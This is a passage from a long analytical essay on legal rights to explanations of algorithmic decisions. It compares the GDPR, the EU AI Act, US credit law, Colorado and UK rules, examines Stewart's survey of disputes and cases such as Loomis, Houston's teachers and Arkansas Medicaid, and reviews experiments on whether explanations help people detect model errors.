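The CJEU held that a member state can't decide the matter in advance like this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or personal data about other people, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR's preamble says that access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but that this should not be a reason to withhold all information.

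So the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. The arrangement resembles Citron and Pasquale's proposal that neutral experts read an audit trail on the person's behalf, and has the same weakness. If the judge sees the formula and our applicant doesn't, the judge has to notice that the hour matters, although the applicant is the one who knows she works nights.

A short explanation often avoids the problem, because "you would have been approved at noon" reveals little about a complicated model. But short explanations can reveal everything about a simple model. As with what-if queries, our applicant could work out lender A's whole formula from three well-chosen counterfactuals with exact scores. Lender A could argue that such a full account discloses its trade secret, and an authority would have to decide whether a formula with four numbers deserves protection.

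### The AI Act's explanations and records

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for people affected by systems on a list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and parts of policing and justice. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

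Article 86 would cover a manager who turns someone down after looking at a score, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, it adds little for fully automated decisions, and the Consumer Credit Directive already covers many loans. Job applicants and benefit claimants whose cases a human decides have the most to gain.

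The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years. They must record what a system is designed to optimise, the reasons for key design choices, where the training data came from and how people labelled the data. These systems must log events automatically, and developers and users must keep the logs for at least six months.

Many of these records would help trace an error to its cause. A file like this for the American health-risk software would have shown that the software predicted costs. But the Act makes the documentation available to authorities, not to the person affected. An equality body, for example, could obtain it through the authority that supervises the market, and our applicant could ask that body to take up her case. The logs might show when the model scored her and which version was used, but the Act doesn't require them to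 contain reasons.

Most of these requirements have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the documentation and logging duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The starting date for Article 86 is less certain. The article belongs to a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer guide from the Austrian Sozialministerium, gives that date, though it predates the Omnibus. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and it is unclear whether a right that depends on that classification can apply before then.

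Article 111(2) may matter more. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their designs change significantly after that. The exemption covers the organisations that use the systems as well as those that make them. Read literally, it means Article 86 doesn't apply to any credit-scoring system that is in use today or arrives before December 2027, until its design changes significantly. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls this a structural gap in the law. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline. A lender that retrains its model every year might argue that retraining isn't a significant design change, so its system is still exempt.

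A court could interpret the exemption more narrowly, because Article 86 would otherwise have almost no effect for years. Until one does, a person rejected by an automated system in December 2026 has a much safer claim under the GDPR than under Article 86.

### American credit law gives reasons but no review

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit applicants regardless of how much of the decision was automated. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a rejection within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

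The official commentary on Regulation B covers odd rules like lender A's. A lender must disclose its actual reasons even when an applicant can't see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lender A could therefore write "time of application" without mentioning the night or the 0.08.

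The commentary also lets lenders use different methods to choose the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and another with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. These methods differ in their baseline, the same choice that made equally correct Shapley values differ.

Compared with all applicants, our applicant loses 0.06 for the hour, 0.05 for her income and 0.02 for her card balance. Suppose the people who barely passed earned $50,000 and owed $5,000 on average, and half of them applied at night, which gives them an average score of 0.51. Compared with them, she loses 0.05 for her income and 0.04 for the hour, but gains 0.04 for her card balance. Income becomes the main reason for the rejection, and her card debt is no longer a reason. The hour is listed either way because the formula has only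 three features. In a model with 200 features, it might rank fifth and be left out of the letter.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders can't use a complex algorithm as an excuse for giving vague reasons. The bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects. But the Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons with or without the circulars.

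Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that rejects an applicant because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it and tell them that they can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Once the applicant disputes an entry, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify.

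This right covers the items in her file, but not how anyone turns them into a score. The bureau has to check her claim that she never missed the March payment, but nobody has to answer her complaint that the formula counts one missed payment too heavily. The lender's notice must also state that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA made much the same argument in Europe and lost, although an American borrower can get reasons from the lender.

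Neither law requires the lender to reconsider. A borrower can sue over discrimination or a missing notice, but if the notice is accurate and the rule is legal, her practical option is to apply again. Our applicant could reapply at noon and score 0.54. The American rules therefore help people seek recourse more than they help them contest decisions. The duty to give reasons is also limited to credit, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gave Kyle Behm no right to learn why he scored "red" when he applied for a supermarket job.

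### Colorado and the United Kingdom

Colorado has replaced the broad AI law it passed in 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI, which was pending in May 2026, delays it.

The act will cover more than credit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as introduced, listed education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applied whenever an automated system materially influenced a decision, so human involvement would not exempt the decision.

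According to the law firm ZwillGen, the signed act will require organisations to describe an adverse decision, and the system's part in it, in plain language within 30 days of the outcome. They must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data it used. People will be able to correct inaccurate data and obtain a meaningful human review, but organisations must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

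The statute leaves the details to the state's attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in August, would require organisations to give specific principal reasons. If a score was among them, the organisation would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. In one example, a tenant pays a double deposit because of a risk score, and the landlord must tell her that she got 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score. If an organisation inferred something from her data, such as her socioeconomic status, it would have to identify the inference too.

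Under these rules, our applicant would probably learn her 0.46. She might learn little more about the hour than she would under Regulation B, because "health condition information" counts as a specific enough reason in the draft, even though it identifies only a kind of data and not what was wrong with it.

Colorado is also more protective of secrecy than the EU. The bill as introduced let an organisation withhold trade secrets if it told the consumer it was doing so, and did not require the organisation to show them to an authority first. The draft rules, however, would require developers who withhold information to cite a legal basis and supply a substitute that doesn't reveal the secret. The introduced bill also gave individuals no new right to sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general.

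The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally permits fully automated decisions, which were previously restricted. The stricter rule remains mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A British applicant can still ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision. But British courts don't have to follow the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, so it is less certain how much that information must include.

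### What our applicant would receive

Suppose lender A's model rejects our applicant without human involvement, and a credit report contributed to the rejection. The table compares what she would get under the GDPR and the two American credit laws.

| | GDPR | American credit laws |
|---|---|---|
| How she gets it | She asks, and the lender normally has a month to answer | The lender must notify her within 30 days |
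| Her data | The personal data lender A holds, including the hour of her application | Her credit file, from the bureau |
| Her score | 0.46 | The bureau's score if lender A used it, but perhaps not the 0.46 |
| Reasons | Which data the model used, and probably how changes would have altered the result | A few factors, such as "time of application" and "income" |
| Origin of the night rule | Not included | Not included |
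| Review | A human must intervene if she asks | None, apart from the bureau's check of disputed entries |

If the income figure is wrong, the European package gives her enough to get a review. She can see the figure, prove the correct one with a payslip and ask lender A to run the application again. In the United States, she might suspect an error when she sees the word "income", but she may have to guess which number the lender used. If the mistake is in her credit file, though, American law gives her an efficient way to correct it.

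Both packages can also alert her to the night rule. The European package is more informative if lender A reports a counterfactual for the hour as well as for her income. The CJEU doesn't clearly require a counterfactual for every feature, and a lender with 200 features would reasonably refuse to report them all.

Neither package includes the model's accuracy or the fact that 7 of 20 retrained versions would have accepted her. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to disclose such conflicts between models, but a lender can comply with all these rules without training a second model. She also can't test what lender A tells her, because none of these laws gives her access to what-if queries.

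### Does a right to contest include a right to an explanation?

The CJEU reasoned that, for fully automated decisions, the main purpose of the information in Article 15(1)(h) is to let people express their views and contest the decision. In its view, the right to contest would not fully protect people who didn't understand the reasons for the decision. BEUC, an umbrella group for consumer organisations, makes a similar argument about Article 86 in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that people who can't see why a system decided against them can't challenge errors and discrimination.

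The GDPR's wording supports a reasonable argument that it doesn't require an explanation of the model's decision. Article 22 lists three safeguards, and an explanation isn't one of them. Recital 71 does include an explanation, but of the decision "reached after such assessment". Because the preceding words mention human intervention, this could mean that a human reviewer must explain the new decision, not that anyone must explain what the model did. The CJEU's contrary reading is now the law, but it depends more on the regulation's purpose than on its text.

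BEUC's claim is also too strong in practice for people like Aisha, whose bank had the wrong debt figures. They need only access to their data and someone with the power to change the decision.

A law could also give the explanation to the reviewer instead of the applicant. The Colorado General Assembly's bill, as introduced, defined a meaningful review as one by a trained person who can override the system, considers the primary evidence and doesn't simply default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. A good reviewer could find the night rule for an applicant who never suspected it. But the reviewer works for the organisation and doesn't know that our applicant works nights, so the applicant would still need a hint that the hour mattered.

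A right to contest a decision seems to imply a right to the information a person needs to identify the error. If the error is a false entry, she needs to see her data. If it is a rule like the night penalty, she needs to know that the model used the hour and roughly how much it mattered, which is an explanation in the CJEU's sense. A right to this information doesn't imply a right to contest, since Americans can receive accurate reasons for a refusal that nobody has to reconsider.

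By the same reasoning, our applicant should have some way to get the training labels checked, because the error is there. Giving her 4,000 loan files would invade other borrowers' privacy, and she would probably learn little from them. A reviewer at lender A could compare those files with the original payment records, but the GDPR requires only that a human intervene and doesn't specify what that person must examine.

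## Does access to reasons and evidence help people win?

Alongside the proposal for what-if queries, Stewart surveyed 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions to try to measure whether using rights to information changes the outcome. Of the disputes that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they obtained some evidence about the system and 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none.

The gap is huge, but Stewart doesn't claim that access caused it, and several of the cases look different in the court documents.

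### How Stewart counted

Stewart searched two legal databases, reviewed about 800 results, and added enforcement actions by American regulators and cases from journalists, academic surveys and advocacy groups. The disputes date from 2012 to 2025 and concern jobs, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and online platforms. Stewart included only formal challenges to decisions in which an algorithm played a material role.

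Challengers had "full" access if they got the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. They had "partial" access if they got the outputs, or could infer patterns from aggregate data, but had neither the inputs nor the logic. A win is a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Pending |
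|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

People with full access did slightly worse than people with partial access. Stewart explains this with two gates. Challengers first have to obtain evidence, and then the law has to recognise their claim. All six losses with full access were suits against online platforms such as Google, Facebook and Grindr, and Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. On this account, the plaintiffs had obtained evidence, but the law did not recognise their claims.

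The distinction between the gates is useful, but the six cases are poor evidence for it. American courts dismissed these suits on the complaints alone, meaning the judges assumed the alleged facts were true and still found no valid claim. The plaintiffs lost before they could demand any documents, so they don't seem to have had full access to anything. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court also relied on the limits of an anti-terrorism law, not on Section 230.

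### Reasons compared with evidence

Stewart separately coded how well the organisation had explained its decision, so reasons can be compared with evidence. Among challengers with access, those given a detailed explanation won 34 of 36 disputes, those given a vague one won 34 of 37, and those given none won 33 of 35. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

Stewart concludes that what an organisation tells people matters far less than whether they can check it. But when nearly everyone with access wins, an explanation can hardly improve the result. Four cases is also a very small sample. And full access can include the system's logic, which is an account of how the decision came about. So the comparison is between reasons an organisation volunteers and material a challenger later extracts from it. This gives people grounds to distrust the volunteered reasons, but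 it doesn't show that they can do without reasons.

### What the numbers can't show

Stewart acknowledges that the association almost certainly reflects which disputes end up in the data. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who find nothing suspicious in the evidence may drop their complaints. Companies facing embarrassing documents often settle, which counts as a win if they pay enough. A strong case may also persuade a judge to grant access, so its strength could explain both the access and the win.

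The challengers also differed in their resources. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their completed cases, as regulators can often demand documents and choose whom to pursue. Among people with private lawyers or no lawyer, 17 of 23 won with access and 1 of 9 won without it, which is still a large difference. The six who lost with access were the platform plaintiffs.

Stewart doesn't discuss a problem with the rule for borderline cases. Stewart coded plaintiffs' access as partial if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalises applicants over 50, and as none if their claims stayed general. But people with specific claims would tend to do better in court wherever those claims came from, so the rule would tend to link access with winning even if access itself didn't help.

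In some cases, the win was access itself. A New Jersey court ordered disclosure of the source code of a DNA analysis program, a French court ordered the release of an algorithm for unemployment benefits, and CK won her right to an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet. All three count as wins with access, but they show only that people can win access, not that access helps them win anything else. Stewart's list also includes Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health-risk software, which did not arise from a patient's complaint.

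Stewart did all the coding alone and recoded 50 of the cases two weeks later. Of those, 47 got the same rating for access and 48 the same outcome. Stewart's coding was consistent, but a second coder might have disagreed with both rounds.

The group of cases without access is the smallest and the most doubtful. Stewart counts 11 completed cases in the summary and 13 in another table, but the full list contains 14, of which challengers lost 13. In three of those losses, Uber or Lyft drivers lost because their contracts required private arbitration. Two others were complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which took no action. In the text, Stewart describes another three, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as cases that people lost despite having evidence, but the list records them as having none.

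That leaves five losses that might show what happens to people without evidence. One of them is Eric Loomis's.

### Loomis had his data but not the weights

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and gave him consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

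Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its method secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It noted that he had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including how many times police had arrested him (12), and could have challenged any wrong answers. The court accepted that he couldn't see how COMPAS turned the answers into scores. His expert had testified that the sentencing judge didn't know which state's population COMPAS had compared him with.

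Stewart coded Loomis as having no access, although Loomis had seen his scores, which counts as partial access under Stewart's own definition. Stewart also writes that the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged the opacity of COMPAS as "a significant problem". The phrase comes from a concurring opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who was describing the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS. She thought the court had made a mistake by refusing to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool.

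It is unclear whether the weights would have helped Loomis. The sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the higher court accepted this. If the judge was right, Loomis could have proved that COMPAS had miscalculated his risk and still received the same sentence. But people often can't tell how much a number influenced them, and this judge had cited the assessment when ruling out probation. The weights would at least have let Loomis find out whether there was a mistake to contest.

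The court upheld his sentence. It made only a limited correction, for later defendants, by requiring reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that the method was secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, that some studies suggested it might disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

### Houston's teachers won because they couldn't check

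The Houston school district began rating teachers in the 2011–12 school year with a "value-added" score, which compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years it reported that 20% to 25% of those teachers left each year.

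The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. According to *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a Texas federal court ruling, the district gave teachers a general explanation of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students who counted towards their scores. It also gave some of them the reason their jobs were at risk, which was insufficient student growth "as reflected by value-added data".

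The teachers could not find out whether the reason was true. To check one score, a teacher would have needed the equations, the code, and the test results of all the students in the comparison. SAS treated the method as a trade secret and kept it from both the teachers and the district. The district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores.

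Correcting a score was just as difficult. The school district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one teacher's score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's report. The district court was troubled that cost took priority over accuracy, and even more troubled by what it called the system's "house-of-cards fragility". If one wrong entry can change everyone's score, a teacher can't verify her own without the data behind all of them.

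The judge relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after their urine samples were destroyed. The controllers knew the accusation and how the laboratory worked, and could question its director, but they couldn't have the samples retested. An appeals court found this unfair, and the Houston judge applied the same reasoning to the teachers. He didn't order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public employer's secret method is incompatible with a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and let the method stay secret.

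The judge let the claim about fair process go to trial and dismissed the others, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for personnel decisions. Under the constitution, a policy needs only some sensible connection to its goal to count as rational, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with effectiveness. The district had already dropped SAS in 2016, and it settled in October 2017. AFT, the national teachers' union, reports that the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

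Houston isn't in Stewart's survey, and it fits the two gates awkwardly because the teachers' lack of access was the merits issue itself, rather than a barrier to reaching the merits. Their case still supports Stewart's broader point, since a reason and a description of the method weren't enough for anybody to find an error. Nobody ever established whether a particular teacher's score was wrong.

Our applicant couldn't use this strategy in the United States because lender A is a private company. The teachers relied on a constitutional right that protects people against the government, the same right Pasquale discusses in connection with the *Loudermill* case.

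### In Arkansas, the algorithm fell over a missing announcement

Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care disabled people in Arkansas received under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm. Almost half the people in the programme lost hours, according to the federal appeals court ruling *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). A group who sued in state court said the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

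In one lawsuit, a federal judge found the department's notices deficient in November 2016 and ordered it to explain in plain terms why it was reducing someone's benefits. The notices had to refer to the method and be as specific as practicable about the person's health. Courts elsewhere had reached similar conclusions, including in an Idaho case where notices of lower Medicaid budgets gave no reason for the cuts. A notice that met the order could help a woman see that the department had overlooked one of her conditions, but it wouldn't by itself restore her hours.

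A separate lawsuit stopped the algorithm. Seven recipients filed it in January 2017 to challenge how the Arkansas Department of Human Services had adopted the new method, according to the department's own timeline. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had failed to give the public the notice that state law requires for a new rule. Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly enacted a rule, according to Davis in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The department tried an emergency rule, and Griffen held it in contempt. The state's supreme court later reversed the contempt finding, but a permanent injunction against the method had already been issued, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

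Stewart lists this case as a win with full access. The recipients' lawyers may well have learned a great deal about the algorithm, and the harm it did persuaded the courts to act quickly. But Griffen based his ruling on the department's failure to properly announce the algorithm. The same argument would have failed against an equally bad algorithm that the department had properly announced.

The win also didn't last long. In January 2019 the department introduced another algorithmic assessment. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who had challenged the first system, reports that the new one found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care. Ginger Elder, Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore had each been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week. After the change, the department decided to end Elder's care and cut Taylor's and Dearmore's hours. All three appealed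 and asked to keep their care until a hearing, as the rules allow, but the department made the cuts anyway. They went without the disputed care for two to three months.

The department called this a mistake and restored their benefits once they sued or their lawyer got in touch. Their complaint alleged that at least 30 other people had appealed on time but kept losing care until a lawyer contacted the department. The Eighth Circuit let the lawsuit continue in December 2022. These people needed a lawyer to make the department follow its own rule about appeals, not an explanation of the algorithm.

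Stewart's survey has categories for failures like this, where people know enough to complain but have nowhere to take the complaint, or where the body that hears it has no clear standard or doesn't put things right. Such failures may rarely reach a court. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reported that 238 Nebraska families had appealed against the state's new way of setting disability benefits. The agency that made the decisions also reviewed the appeals, and it had reversed none. It seems unlikely that all 238 decisions were right.

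An appeal can also succeed too late to help. In their investigation of how private Medicare insurers use algorithms, Ross and Herman quote a hospice executive in New York whose patients have about three months to live, but the appeals process can last two and a half years.

### Job applicants who worked from the outside

Job applicants have sometimes gathered useful evidence without an explanation or cooperation from the company. One applied to iTutorGroup, which hires online English tutors. According to the complaint by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, she gave her real date of birth and the company rejected her at once. The next day she applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical information, and it offered her an interview. The EEOC alleged that the software automatically rejected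 women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

Stewart attributes this result to patterns the agency found across many applicants. The patterns were surely important for proving the extent of the practice, but the applicant first ran a what-if query without anyone's permission. It worked because a single test can reveal a flat rule about age. A score that depended on 200 features would have been much harder to catch this way, and a rejected borrower can rarely reapply with a false birth date without committing fraud.

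Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success. He had no access to the code and no useful reasons for the rejections, but one rejection had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read his application. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his main discrimination claims proceed, and in May 2025 the judge allowed him to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

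The table separates what the challengers in these disputes had.

| Dispute | Reason given | Data and outputs | Weights or code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | The crime, his record and high risk scores | His scores and 21 answers | Withheld | Sentence unchanged, warnings for later cases |
| Houston | Low value-added scores | Own ratings and student lists | Withheld from teachers, partly open to their expert | Settlement restricting the scores |
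| Arkansas, 2016–2019 | Notices that a court found deficient | Own assessments and hours | Not needed for the ruling | Injunction, then another algorithm |
| iTutorGroup | None that mentioned age | Results of two applications | Not needed to expose the age rule | $365,000 settlement |
| Mobley | None that he could use | A run of rejections with their times | None when the judge let the case proceed | Undecided in May 2025 |

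Outputs were most useful in the hiring cases, where the suspected fault was a pattern that people could see from outside. Code and weights would have mattered more to Loomis and the teachers, who suspected that somebody had miscalculated a number. But the teachers' expert found that access to the code wasn't enough. How much challengers could do with a reason depended on whether they had something to check it against.

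### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation in a way that lawsuits can't, because researchers choose at random who gets one. Most of these experiments test people who review or use a model's output, and the results have been discouraging.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

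Showing people how a model works can have a similar effect. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some could see the formula's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of a short formula were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing when the formula had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Making a model interpretable may therefore not make its errors obvious, although estimating an apartment price is different from examining a rule that one has a personal reason to question.

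In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. A good model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Heat maps did little to prevent this, even though they highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them, and the difference of about two points could easily have been chance.

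People affected by a decision may respond differently from a reviewer, since they have a motive to look for mistakes and know facts that the reviewer doesn't. There is less evidence about them, and much of it concerns how they feel. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, presented a loan decision to 267 people. Explanations made the information participants received seem fairer, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study didn't test whether an explanation helped anyone identify a wrong rejection. An explanation that only makes a rejection feel fair could discourage people from contesting one that is wrong.

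Reviewers may rely less on a model's mistakes if they judge the case before seeing its output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that made people think before relying on an AI system, for example by showing its recommendation only after they had made their own decision. With 199 participants, these interfaces reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations alone did, but participants liked them less. A reviewer at lender A could likewise read our applicant's file and write down a decision before seeing the 0.46. The reviewer could then compare their own judgement with the model's reasons, and would have cause to ask about the hour if the two didn't match.

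## Can wrong outcomes be corrected without explanations?

A reviewer who writes down a decision before seeing the model's score could also decide without ever seeing it. A loan officer at lender A would read our applicant's file, talk to her and decide without using her score of 0.46. If the officer approved the loan, the applicant would have a corrected outcome without anyone having to explain the model. Audits, certification and public justification are also meant to correct mistakes without explaining the model.

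### A fresh human decision

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) describes a customer who rejects a bank's justification for refusing a loan. The bank might then have to process the application again with a human reviewer. A new review can correct almost any mistake about one person, provided the reviewer has an accurate file, enough time and the authority to approve the loan. The reviewer can accept a payslip that disproves the recorded income, consider a job contract that the model never saw, and ignore the time of day the customer applied. But a new review doesn't help people who don't complain, and the reviewer may make new mistakes.

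It also helps if the person knows what to bring. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, compare two American background checks. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because her report included a drug charge against another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. She at least knew what she had to disprove. (The screening company said it couldn't alter its sources, so the next employer to order an instant report would have seen the charge too.)

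Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to speak or walk. The manager of her apartment complex ordered a check from a product called CrimSAFE, which reported only that Mikhail had a disqualifying record, without the date, nature or outcome of any charge. Mikhail had no convictions, but the manager turned him away, and by the time Arroyo learned the reasons, it was too late to do much about them.

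Even if the manager had agreed to reconsider, there would have been nothing to review without the record behind the CrimSAFE result. Arroyo needed that record. It is much less than an account of how CrimSAFE works, but it is part of the explanation of why the manager refused her son.

### Counting mistakes across groups

An auditor can look for mistakes by comparing a model's error rates for different groups. This requires the decisions, what happened afterwards and who belongs to which group, but not the model's formula. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, describes a classifier that detects cancerous moles better than dermatologists overall but does badly on dark skin. Robbins points out that it doesn't treat skin colour as a reason for or against cancer. It is just worse at detecting cancer in these patients, so an explanation of one patient's result might look sensible,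 while a comparison of error rates would reveal the problem.

Correcting outcomes is harder for Lender A because it can't observe whether the people it rejects would have repaid. Suppose it lends to a random sample of 1,000 night-time applicants, whatever their scores. Their scores average 0.53, but 610 of them repay. The lender could then add 0.08 to every night-time score. Our applicant would rise to 0.54 and get her loan without anyone finding out that faulty software once recorded 80 repaid loans as defaults.

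However, if that software is still running, it will record some of the new repayments as defaults too. The audit might then find a repayment rate of 53% and confirm the penalty. Somebody also has to think of grouping applicants by the hour. They might get the idea from a night-shift worker's complaint or from an explanation that includes the hour.

Auditors can also reach different conclusions about the same system. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* discusses a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who receive reports of possible child maltreatment see a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator. The county published much of its data and invited outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions and concluded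 that the disparities had less effect only because staff distrusted the scores. Another critic argued that the tool discriminates against the poor.

Some of these findings may be compatible, since unequal predictions can lead to more equal decisions if people overrule the right ones. In that case, the staff corrected a fault in the scores without needing an explanation. But an auditor who looked only at the final decisions would have credited the model with an improvement the staff made by overruling it.

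Even a conclusive audit is about groups, so it can't tell our applicant whether her own rejection was wrong.

### Testing models like medicines

Doctors recommend paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex London has used such cases to argue against demanding explanations for every medical decision that involves AI. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) draw on London's work and attribute our trust in medicines to clinical trials and the institutions behind them. A regulator could similarly test a classifier's reliability before certifying it, and keep checking it in use.

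Certification can catch models that are unreliable in general, or for any group that the test includes, but much depends on the test. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk would have done well on old hospital records, because the records contained the same pattern. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed the error without anyone understanding the model. Patients with asthma would have missed the treatment that had kept them safe, and their outcomes would have been worse. But that would have meant harming patients, whereas people who saw what the model had learned could question it beforehand.

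Doctors also get feedback on medicines that lenders don't get on rejected applications. A patient who is still in pain can tell the doctor, who tries something else, but a rejected applicant can't show that she would have repaid.

A good record also doesn't justify every decision. Robbins imagines that the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, and a nurse asks why. It would be absurd to answer that the sponge must belong there because the best surgeon left it. Likewise, certification would give our applicant a reason to trust lender A's model in general, but it wouldn't rebut evidence that the model was wrong about her.

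A regulator must also check what the model predicts reliably. The American health-risk software would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs. To see the problem, the regulator would have to know what the developers had trained it to predict and what hospitals used it for. This information is already part of an explanation of the model's origins, and the licences Malgieri and Pasquale propose would require developers to supply something like it.

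### Justifying the outcome instead

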